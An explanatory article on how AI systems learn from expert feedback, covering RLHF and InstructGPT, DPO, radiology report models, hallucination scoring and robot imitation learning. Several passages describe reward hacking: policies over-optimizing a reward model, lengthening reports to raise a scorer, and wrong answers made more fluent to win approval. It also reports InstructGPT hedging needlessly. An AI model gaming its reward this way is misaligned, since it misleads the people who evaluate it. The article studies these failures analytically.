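# Learning from expert feedback: how it makes AI systems more accurate, and where it stops working

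## What expert feedback is and how a system learns from it

Expert feedback is a judgement, by someone trained in a task, that developers use to change how an AI system behaves. For example, a radiologist might correct a draft report on a chest X-ray, a mathematician might mark the line where a proof goes wrong, or a lawyer might pick the better of two contract clauses. A training procedure then uses these judgements as data to make small changes to the system. Most widely used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, were trained partly on human judgements, though not all of the judges were experts.

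Developers turn to experts mainly when they have no easier way to tell good answers from bad ones. A computer can check a sum, or play a game of chess to the end to see who won, but it has no comparable way to check whether a letter to a frightened patient is medically sound and fit to send.

### How a loss or a reward changes a system

A trained system is a long calculation. It turns the input into numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or codes for pieces of words, then multiplies and adds them using another set of numbers, called weights. The result is a probability for each possible output. An image classifier gives a probability to each diagnosis. A language model gives one to every possible next piece of a word, picks a piece, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Large models have billions of weights, which are set automatically during training. Researchers call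 the system a policy when they treat it simply as a rule that turns an input into an answer or an action.

A simple example with two weights shows what training does. Suppose a program uses two measurements to estimate the probability that a mole is malignant. One mole scores 1 for an irregular border and 2 for width, and the weights are 0.5 for border and −0.25 for width. The weighted total is 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0, which a standard formula (the logistic function) converts into a probability of 50%. A dermatologist then says the mole is malignant.

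The loss measures how badly the program did against that verdict. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the expert's answer, which makes the loss 0.69 here. Training uses calculus to work out how strongly the loss responds to each weight, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With a typical step size, the weights become 0.6 and −0.05. The width weight moved twice as far because the width measurement was twice as large. The same mole now gets a total of 0.5, a probability of 62% and a loss of 0.47. Training repeats this over thousands or millions of examples, and the weights settle where the total loss is low.

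Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a target answer. The policy produces several answers, and a person or another program scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. If four drafts of the same report score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the two drafts that scored 1 become more likely and the other two less likely.

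A loss computed on an expert's own answer pulls the policy towards what the expert did. A reward only ranks the answers the policy already produces, so it can't reveal a good answer that the policy never produces. But it doesn't tie the policy to the expert's way of working, so the policy can score well with an answer that no expert would have written.

### Six forms of feedback

One example illustrates all six. A system is drafting a report on a chest X-ray that shows a broken rib on the left side.

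The oldest form of expert feedback is an example to imitate. A radiologist writes a report on a film, and the system learns to produce her text from that film. The system learns from every word, so each report provides a lot of information, but reports are slow to write. Examples also cover only the situations that experts get into. A careful driver never ends up partly off the road, so recordings of careful driving don't show how to get back onto it.

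Corrections fill some of that gap. The system acts first, and the expert then replaces what it got wrong, for example by changing "no fracture" to "fracture of the left seventh rib". A robot's operator corrects it by taking over the controls when its arm is about to miss. In both cases, the system receives the right action for the exact situation in which its own action was wrong.

In a preference comparison, the radiologist reads two draft reports on the same film and picks the better one. Each choice gives the system at most one bit of information and doesn't include the reason for it. But comparisons are quick to make, and people can often recognise the better report when they would struggle to write the ideal one. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and use it to score new answers during training.

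When a system writes out its reasoning, an expert can mark each step. Suppose the system writes that the technician took the film from front to back, that the heart looks wide, and that the heart must therefore be enlarged. Films taken from front to back magnify the heart, so the radiologist accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. Researchers call this step-by-step feedback process supervision. Feedback on the final answer only, called outcome supervision, would not have shown which step was wrong. If the patient's heart happened to be enlarged anyway, outcome supervision would have rewarded the bad inference.

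A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that an answer to a question should meet or avoid. The radiologist might give 5 points for naming the broken rib, 3 for giving the correct side, and −4 for recommending a scan that the patient does not need. Another model, the grader, checks whether a draft meets each criterion. A draft that names the rib and the side but recommends the scan gets 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 points out of a possible 8, so the learner receives a reward of 0.5. The expert writes one rubric per question, which the grader can then apply to every answer.

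Finally, the expert can mark the evidence that should decide the answer. The radiologist outlines the fracture on the film, and the system receives the outline, called a rationale, along with the diagnosis. Developers can then add a penalty to the loss whenever the system's decision depends on pixels outside the outline. The penalty is meant to stop the system from using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, if one hospital treats most of the serious injuries, its stamp in the corner of the film predicts fractures fairly well. The other five forms of feedback might not reveal that a system had learned to rely on the stamp.

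### Accuracy and approval

Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that match the gold answer, which is the answer treated as correct for measurement. Approval is the share of answers that judges accept, whether or not they are correct. The two are easy to confuse when reporting results.

When a reward comes from judges, training pushes up their approval, and accuracy improves only so far as the judges can tell right from wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 60 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Accuracy is 70% and approval is 80%. If training changes only the style of the 30 wrong answers, making them more fluent and confident, and the judge then accepts 28 of them, approval rises to 88% while accuracy stays at 70%.

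Measuring accuracy therefore requires reference answers that don't come from the judge whose approval the system is trained to get. Sometimes developers can get them from a direct check, such as running a program's tests or taking a biopsy of a mole. Often there is only expert opinion, so developers typically have several experts answer independently, then take the majority view or send disagreements to a senior specialist.

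Accuracy on such a test means agreement with the panel, so a system is marked wrong wherever it corrects one of the panel's errors. If the panel is right on 87% of the questions, a system that answers every question correctly will score 87%, while one that always gives the panel's answer, including its errors, will score 100%.

Commercial tests of professional work are of this kind. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, describes one from Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells expert feedback to AI developers. It covers medicine, law, management consulting and investment banking, and Mercor's contractors help to create both the tasks and the rubrics. A high score shows that a model does what those professionals wanted, which is useful to know but is a different kind of fact from a biopsy result. The standard may not carry over from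 one employer to another. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports an argument by Adarsh Hiremath, one of Mercor's chief executives, that a model can do well on a public test and still fail on the policies and unusual cases of a particular business. Hiremath has an interest in saying this because he sells custom tests to businesses, but the point seems right.

### Random and systematic errors

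Experts make mistakes, and how much the mistakes matter depends less on their number than on whether different experts make the same ones.

Suppose a radiologist is right on 77% of yes-or-no questions about fractures, and three such radiologists vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right, or exactly two are:

0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 = 0.457 + 0.409 = 0.866

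So the vote is right about 87% of the time, ten percentage points more often than any single voter. With five voters, it is right about 92% of the time. Errors of this kind are random, so pooling votes reduces their effect.

Suppose instead that all three trained in the same tradition and miss the same fractures, those behind the collarbone, and that these account for the whole 23%. All three then give the wrong answer on every such film, so the majority is right 77% of the time. A hundred voters who miss the same fractures would do no better, because the error is systematic.

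Real panels presumably fall in between. If all the radiologists misread the same 10% of films and their other errors are independent, with each still right 77% of the time overall, a majority vote of three is right about 85% of the time. Adding more voters brings accuracy closer to 90% but never above it.

The same split between random and shared errors determines what a system learns, because training on many examples works like a vote. If labels for an ordinary sort of film are right 77% of the time and wrong at random, the loss is lowest when the system gives the correct answer a probability of about 77%. Because that is more than half, a system that reports the likelier answer will be right nearly every time on such films. It can therefore be more accurate than any of the experts who labeled its training data. But when the experts all miss hidden fractures, they label every such film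 "no fracture". The system learns to give the same answer, and more labels from those experts only make it more confident.

### Kappa: measuring agreement between judges

Since gold answers are often unavailable, researchers commonly report how far judges agree with one another, their inter-rater agreement. Raw agreement flatters the judges, because two people flipping coins agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

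kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two judges compare pairs of answers, each picks the first answer half the time, and they agree on 74% of the pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48, which is just under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

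Percentages of agreement are hard to compare across studies because chance agreement depends on how unevenly the verdicts are split. Two radiologists who each call 90% of films normal would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, only slightly higher than that of the two judges above, who agreed 74% of the time.

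A high kappa shows that judges are consistent, though people often take it to mean that they are right. In the fracture example, when the three radiologists err independently, any two of them agree on only about 65% of films. If fractured and healthy films are equally common and the radiologists misread both kinds equally often, their kappa is only 0.29, yet their majority vote is right 87% of the time. The radiologists with the shared blind spot have a kappa of 1 but are right 77% of the time. A company that gives all its judges the same detailed instructions should expect kappa to rise, but it needs other evidence, such as biopsies or outside judges, to learn whether accuracy rose too.

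### The market for expert feedback

For years, the typical person training AI was a crowd worker doing simple, repetitive online jobs, such as labelling objects in photographs. This suited systems whose mistakes anyone could see, but it takes a lawyer to notice what is wrong with a legal brief drafted by a model. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes a shift during 2026 towards professional gigs, in which people review AI-generated work, evaluate answers or demonstrate how they approach a problem.

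In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. The top pay rates are not typical. In January, Mercor's website gave an average of $86 an hour, and Angelo found listings from $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. An AI system interviews applicants, and Mercor's staff then review the interviews.

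More figures are public for Mercor than for any other company. It raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier, and Riley reports that its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes of more than five million experts in its network "getting paid" to train models. Far fewer work at any one time. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. These contractors make up 0.6% of the network and earn an average of roughly $133 each per day. At January's average hourly rate, that is about eleven hours of work a week, so for most of them it is probably a side job.

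Prices like these favour forms of feedback that get more use out of each hour of an expert's time. At $86 an hour, a comparison that takes six minutes costs $8.60, and 50,000 of them cost $430,000. A rubric for one question that takes three hours to write costs $258. A grader can use it to score every answer the system gives to that question, but any criterion the expert forgot will be missing from every score.

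## InstructGPT: learning from comparisons of answers

In 2022, OpenAI's largest language model, GPT-3, could write fluently on almost any subject but often failed to do what people asked. It had learned to continue text from the web, where a request often appears in a list of similar ones. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more ideas for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, by having about 40 contractors write and compare answers. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came from earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games.

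### From rankings to rewards

In the first stage of training, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also made up, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The later stages all started from the resulting supervised model.

Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Most of the answers came from supervised models. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model with 6 billion weights that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

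Nobody tells the reward model what that number should be. Training adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict the contractors' choices, using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73, a 73% chance that a contractor prefers A. A difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. OpenAI shifted all the scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged 0. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the contractor's choice, so in the first example it is 0.31 if she picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. Training then raises the score of the answer she picked relative to the other.

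Finally, OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts, with no new human judgements. The reward model scored the policy's answers, but training did not aim at the score alone. It aimed at this:

score − β × ln(probability of the answer now / its probability under the supervised model)

The subtracted part is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and OpenAI set its strength, β, to 0.02. An answer that has become 1,000 times likelier therefore loses 0.02 × 6.9 = 0.14 points, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. The penalty can be much larger for long answers. If an answer consists of 100 pieces of words and each has become twice as likely, it loses 1.39 points.

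OpenAI added the penalty because the reward model was trained mainly on answers like the supervised model's, which makes the reward model's scores unreliable for very different text. Contractors gave poor ratings to models trained without the penalty and to models trained with its strength, β, set to 2. The best values of β were around 0.01 to 0.02.

For any set of scores, one policy strikes the best possible balance between score and penalty:

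ideal probability of an answer = its starting probability × e^(score / β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to that prompt add up to 1. Real training runs stop well short of this ideal, but the formula shows the direction they move in. An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Among answers that it would give, small differences in score have a large effect. With β at 0.02, an advantage of 0.1 points multiplies the odds in an answer's favour by e^5, or about 148.

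### The contractors and their effect on accuracy

OpenAI hired the contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They had passed a screening test that measured how well they spotted sensitive content and how often their rankings matched those of OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI gave them detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. So they were trained to judge answers, but OpenAI did not choose them for knowledge of medicine, law or programming. Of the 19 who answered a survey, seven had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. OpenAI generally told them to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked.

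Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which is a kappa of roughly 0.45 if chance agreement is 50%. Reward models trained on some contractors' comparisons predicted the other contractors' choices 70% of the time, nearly as often as a fellow contractor would. Most comparisons were made by only one person, so OpenAI relied on the reward model to average out individual mistakes.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the contractors who trained it.

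Accuracy is harder to summarise. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising an article, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of answers and GPT-3 in 41%. This is a kind of mistake that a careful non-expert can catch, because the source is right there. Automatic tests of the largest models gave more mixed results:

| Test | GPT-3 | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | InstructGPT |
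|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage (0–100) | 64 | 58 | 44 | 60 |
| DROP: reasoning over a passage (0–100) | 28 | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| French-to-English translation (0–100) | 39 | 37 | 24 | 34 |

The last two columns differ because reinforcement learning made the model worse at reading and translation. OpenAI therefore mixed ordinary text prediction back into that stage, which produced InstructGPT. This recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation but did little for DROP, where most of the loss had occurred during the imitation stage.

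TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Imitation barely improved the score, while comparisons nearly tripled it. This is the paper's best evidence that comparisons can do something imitation doesn't. However, the gain depended on the wording of the prompt. When OpenAI added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, InstructGPT's share of true and informative answers fell from 69% to 32%.

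InstructGPT's remaining faults partly reflect what the contractors preferred. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that nobody can accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this hedging came from their instructions to contractors to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model cited theories from unnamed experts. The contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness during training, but OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluation.

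### Whether comparisons add knowledge

The contractors' choices might have taught InstructGPT new facts, or they might have made it use facts it had already learned from the web. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more direct test, in which GPT-4 answered the same multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. Its average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. On TruthfulQA, however, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before RLHF and far better after.

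Both results make sense if tuning mainly changes which parts of a model's existing knowledge appear in its answers. The web contains both the proverb that you can't teach an old dog new tricks and plenty of evidence that you can. A model that predicts text is likely to produce the proverb, but a judge looking for a true answer will prefer the correction. Exam answers are harder to improve this way, because tuning can't bring out an answer the model never learned.

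The small amount of data also makes it unlikely that InstructGPT learned many facts from comparisons. A ranking of nine answers, with ties allowed, contains at most 23 bits of information. Even if all 33,000 rankings had covered nine answers, they would fit into less than 100 kilobytes, about the size of 16,000 words of plain text. Training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT also got better at following instructions in French and explaining computer code, although over 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it was about code. On one question about a piece of code, GPT-3 gave the answer about half the time without this training.

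So comparisons mostly train a model to favour some of the answers it can already produce, which can still raise accuracy a lot. If a model names the right diagnosis in one draft out of four, and the judges recognise it, training can make the model usually give that diagnosis. An expert's judgement is more useful than a layperson's when a layperson couldn't tell the right draft from the other three, because training can't favour the right draft unless the judges recognise it. An expert can also teach the model a little, by choosing between two diagnoses to which it assigns equal probability. GPT-4's flat exam scores don't rule this out, because OpenAI did no specific training for the exams.

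Tuning also made GPT-4 less calibrated. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a broad multiple-choice test before tuning and significantly less so afterwards. Calibration also varies between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right. When GPT-3.5 was about as confident, only 55% were right.

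OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training method, but the formula for the ideal policy suggests a likely cause. A text predictor does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, whereas reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest. Suppose the untuned model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the reward model scores the first 0.1 points higher. With InstructGPT's β, the ideal policy gives the first answer a probability of 99.6%, although the evidence for it is no stronger.

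### Over-optimization of the reward model

A reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Measuring this with real people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's reward model in place of the humans. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they trained policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' answers with InstructGPT's model, treating its score as the true one.

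The small models' scores kept climbing throughout. The true score rose at first and then fell, following this curve:

true score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm in InstructGPT's penalty. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, chosen only to show the shape, the curve looks like this:

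| Distance d | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 6 | 7.4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.89 |

For any values of a and b, the policy performs best at d = e^(a/b − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, it is only as good as it was before tuning, and beyond that it is worse.

A similar curve, d × (a − b × d), applies when the policy stays fixed, writes n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and found that it still fit with n up to 60,000.

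Most of the decline probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, which is the explanation Gao and colleagues give. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. If the reward model's errors were only random noise, part of each gain in its score would be illusory, but under simple assumptions the true score would never fall.

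Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The drift penalty stopped the policy earlier on the curve but did not improve the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. A more promising remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. They calculate that doing this k times over the same total distance would add b × d × ln k to the true score, but they did not test it.

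Their experiment can't show what happens when human judgements are wrong, because the large model's judgements were correct by definition. Human judges also make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. A later section covers models that win approval for wrong answers.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is laborious, since it involves training a reward model and then repeatedly generating and scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, gets rid of both steps. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy and solves it for the score:

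score = β × ln(ideal probability / starting probability) + β × ln Z

So any policy can be read as the ideal policy for some set of scores, and its probabilities reveal what those scores are. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels out, which is fortunate because nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible answer. That leaves:

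probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln ratio of A − ln ratio of B))

where each ratio is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The loss works as before, but now it adjusts the policy directly.

Suppose β is 0.1 and a radiologist preferred report A to report B. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the formula gives 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training makes A five times as likely and B one-fifth as likely, the formula gives 58% and the loss falls to 0.55. In effect, the policy also serves as the reward model.

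DPO does not remove over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

### Radiology reports

Several research groups have used DPO on models that draft reports from chest X-rays. Ideally, radiologists would compare the drafts, but Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, judge this too expensive at the scale required. Instead, they use reports that radiologists have already written in their routine work. Their model writes four drafts for each X-ray, and a program scores each draft against the radiologist's report. The best and worst drafts form a preference pair for DPO. The larger of their two training sets has 148,000 examples,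 and no radiologist had to make a new judgement to produce it.

Tuning a model to a scoring program can raise its score without improving its reports. One of the programs, a language model called GREEN, tended to give tuned models higher scores the longer their reports were. When a draft was longer than the radiologist's report, Hein and colleagues therefore divided its GREEN score by the ratio of the two lengths, so a draft that scored 0.6 but was 50% longer got 0.4. Their best model set a record at the time on a measure that checks reports for 14 labels, such as fracture and pneumonia, and its average performance on six other X-ray tasks stayed about the same.

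*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) addresses one type of factual error. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with the patient's previous one, and their reports correctly describe what has changed. A model that imitates these reports will write that a shadow has grown since the last exam even when it has no earlier exam to compare.

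To build preference pairs, Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 19,806 real reports without references to earlier exams. "Consolidation has worsened", for example, became "Consolidation is present". The rewritten report was the preferred answer and the original was the rejected one. GPT-4 caught only about 60% of the references, but the tuned models still wrote 3.2 to 4.8 times fewer lines about invented exams, and their scores on automatic measures of clinical accuracy held up. The missed references probably did little harm because they appeared in both versions of a report, so they weren't part of the difference the model learned from.

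Errors that run in one direction are more damaging. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, compared existing reports with radiologists' separate reading of the same X-rays. The reports had left out 11% of cases of fluid around the lungs, 38% of cases of partly collapsed lung and 44% of enlarged hearts. The original radiologists had not necessarily missed these. In intensive care, for instance, a doctor may order an X-ray to check the position of a tube, and the report may not mention that the heart is slightly large. But a model trained on such reports learns that leaving out an enlarged heart is correct.

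Kobayashi and colleagues change the loss to account for findings that radiologists leave out of their reports. They make two versions of each draft, one that mentions a finding and one that doesn't. If the radiologist's report mentions the finding, the first version is preferred. If it doesn't, they treat the case as unknown rather than negative, and use an estimate of how common the finding is to subtract the expected effect of cases where it was present but unreported. The tuned models detected more of the omitted findings. The correction assumes that, for a given type and severity of finding, radiologists leave it out at random, which seems doubtful if omissions depend on why the doctor ordered the X-ray.

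Their survey also shows how preference tuning had changed by August 2026, at least in radiology. Developers still start with imitation and then use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. But the reward now often comes from an automatic measure of how well a draft matches the radiologist's report, instead of a model of human preferences. Some developers also train the model to write out its reasoning first. Researchers who use DPO tend to construct the pairs by editing or scoring drafts, so the radiologist mainly contributes the original report. Reward models trained on human comparisons are still used in research. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, fits its reward model with Bradley–Terry and points out that earlier studies rarely asked how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data behind its reward model.

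### Scoring rules that reward guessing

When automatic scores replace judges, the scoring rule becomes important. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual rule encourages models to make things up. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. OpenAI's shorter account, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" is certain to earn nothing.

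Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. The first guesses on the remaining 400 and gets 40 right, while the second answers "I don't know" to all 400. The first has the higher accuracy, 64% to 60%, although it gives 360 wrong answers. If the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would get 640 − 360 = 280 points and the second 600.

In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, a co-author of the paper, recommends scoring of this kind, with one point for a right answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative mark for an error. If an error loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. Kalai and colleagues want the developers of the best-known tests to change their scoring, because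 a separate test for invented facts would have little effect while the main rankings still rewarded guessing.

Scoring can't be the only reason models invent facts, since they do so before anyone tunes them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well will produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. If its training text gives no clue to someone's birthday, a good text predictor spreads its probability over many dates and then writes one of them. Tuning could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but according to Vempala, tuning usually discourages that reply by penalising it as heavily as an error. This would also help explain why GPT-4's calibration got worse.

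InstructGPT suggests that the outcome depends on what the judges reward. Its contractors rewarded humility, and the model ended up hedging even on a simple question about a pumpkin.

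## Robots: learning from an operator's corrections

A robot has to continue from wherever its last movement left it, whereas a bad answer from InstructGPT to one prompt didn't affect its answer to the next. If the robot picks up a plug slightly crooked, every later movement starts from a crooked grip, which a careful operator's demonstrations may never show.

### Why copying demonstrations fails

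The simplest way to train a robot is behaviour cloning, in which an operator performs the task many times by remote control and a policy learns to copy her actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tried this in a computer racing game where the kart can fall off the track. A human player steered, and a simple program learned to predict the steering from the image on the screen. Recording more laps did not reduce the program's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the program trained to copy the expert often got stuck against one.

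Ross and Bagnell had already proved how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong step costs at most one point, and the policy disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the steps in the expert's own runs. Then:

extra cost of copying ≤ T² × ε

One T comes from the number of steps at which the policy can go wrong, and the other from the number of later steps that one mistake can ruin. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which allows every step to be wrong. This can happen because the 1% is an average over the expert's run. The policy could be right on 99 of those steps and always wrong on the first, like a driver who takes the wrong road out of town and never gets back to the planned route.

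Usually the errors are more spread out. If the policy has an independent 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers from its first mistake, the chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99^t. Adding this up over 100 steps gives an average of about 37 wrong steps. A policy with the same error rate that recovers at once would average one.

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if the policy never recovers | Wrong steps if it recovers at once |
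|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 200 | 114.3 | 2 |

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to ask the expert about the situations that the policy gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and a policy learns to copy her.
2. The policy performs the task, mistakes included, while the expert records what she would have done in each situation.
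3. The new records join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the developers keep whichever policy performs best in a final check.

The limit on the extra cost becomes, apart from a constant:

extra cost with DAgger ≤ u × T × ε

Here ε is the error rate in situations that the policies themselves reached, and u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the limit is 1 if a mistake loses a single step, and 5 if it takes five steps to put right. If one wrong action ruins the whole task, as when a robot drops a glass, u is as large as T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than copying's. The proof also requires roughly u × T rounds of training, and it assumes that some policy of the chosen kind can match the expert in all the situations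 collected, which is harder than matching her on runs without mistakes.

In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 steering decisions. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

DAgger is awkward to use on real machines. The expert has to keep steering even though her steering has no effect on the kart, and a robot left to make its own mistakes may break something. HG-DAgger, a variant from 2019, lets the operator watch and take over when the robot is doing badly. The robot then learns to copy what she did.

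### HIL-SERL: practice with an operator at hand

Copying corrections still limits the robot to what the operator can do. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined operator takeovers with trial and error in a system called HIL-SERL. For most tasks, the operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure to train an image classifier that detects when the task is done. She then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Next, the robot practises and earns a reward when the classifier detects success. Meanwhile, the operator holds a controller and takes over if the robot gets stuck or is about to go wrong.

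A reward that comes only at the end doesn't show which earlier actions helped. HIL-SERL therefore trains a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action:

value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the next action

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later success is worth less. With γ at 0.97, an action that leads to success in 10 steps is worth 0.97^10 = 0.74, and one that leads to it in 20 steps is worth 0.54. Training then makes high-value actions more likely.

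Corrections go into both the record of everything that happened on the robot and the collection of demonstrations, which supplies half of each training batch. The robot's own actions go only into the record. Training therefore uses the operator's actions more often than the robot's, but it doesn't force the robot to copy them. If a correction doesn't lead to success, its estimated value falls.

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with behaviour cloning on the same amount of human data:

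| Task | Hours of training | Success, copying | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per run, copying | Seconds per run, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fitting part of a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
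| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

Across all tasks, average success rose from 49.7% to 100%. Corrections don't explain all of the gain. In one task, the robot learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, a motion too fast for an operator to interrupt. It had 30 demonstrations and no corrections, yet its success rate rose from 8% to 100%.

HIL-SERL became a standard baseline, but other laboratories have not always matched its perfect scores. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) averaged 81% with HIL-SERL on five tasks of their own, including 85% on inserting a memory card.

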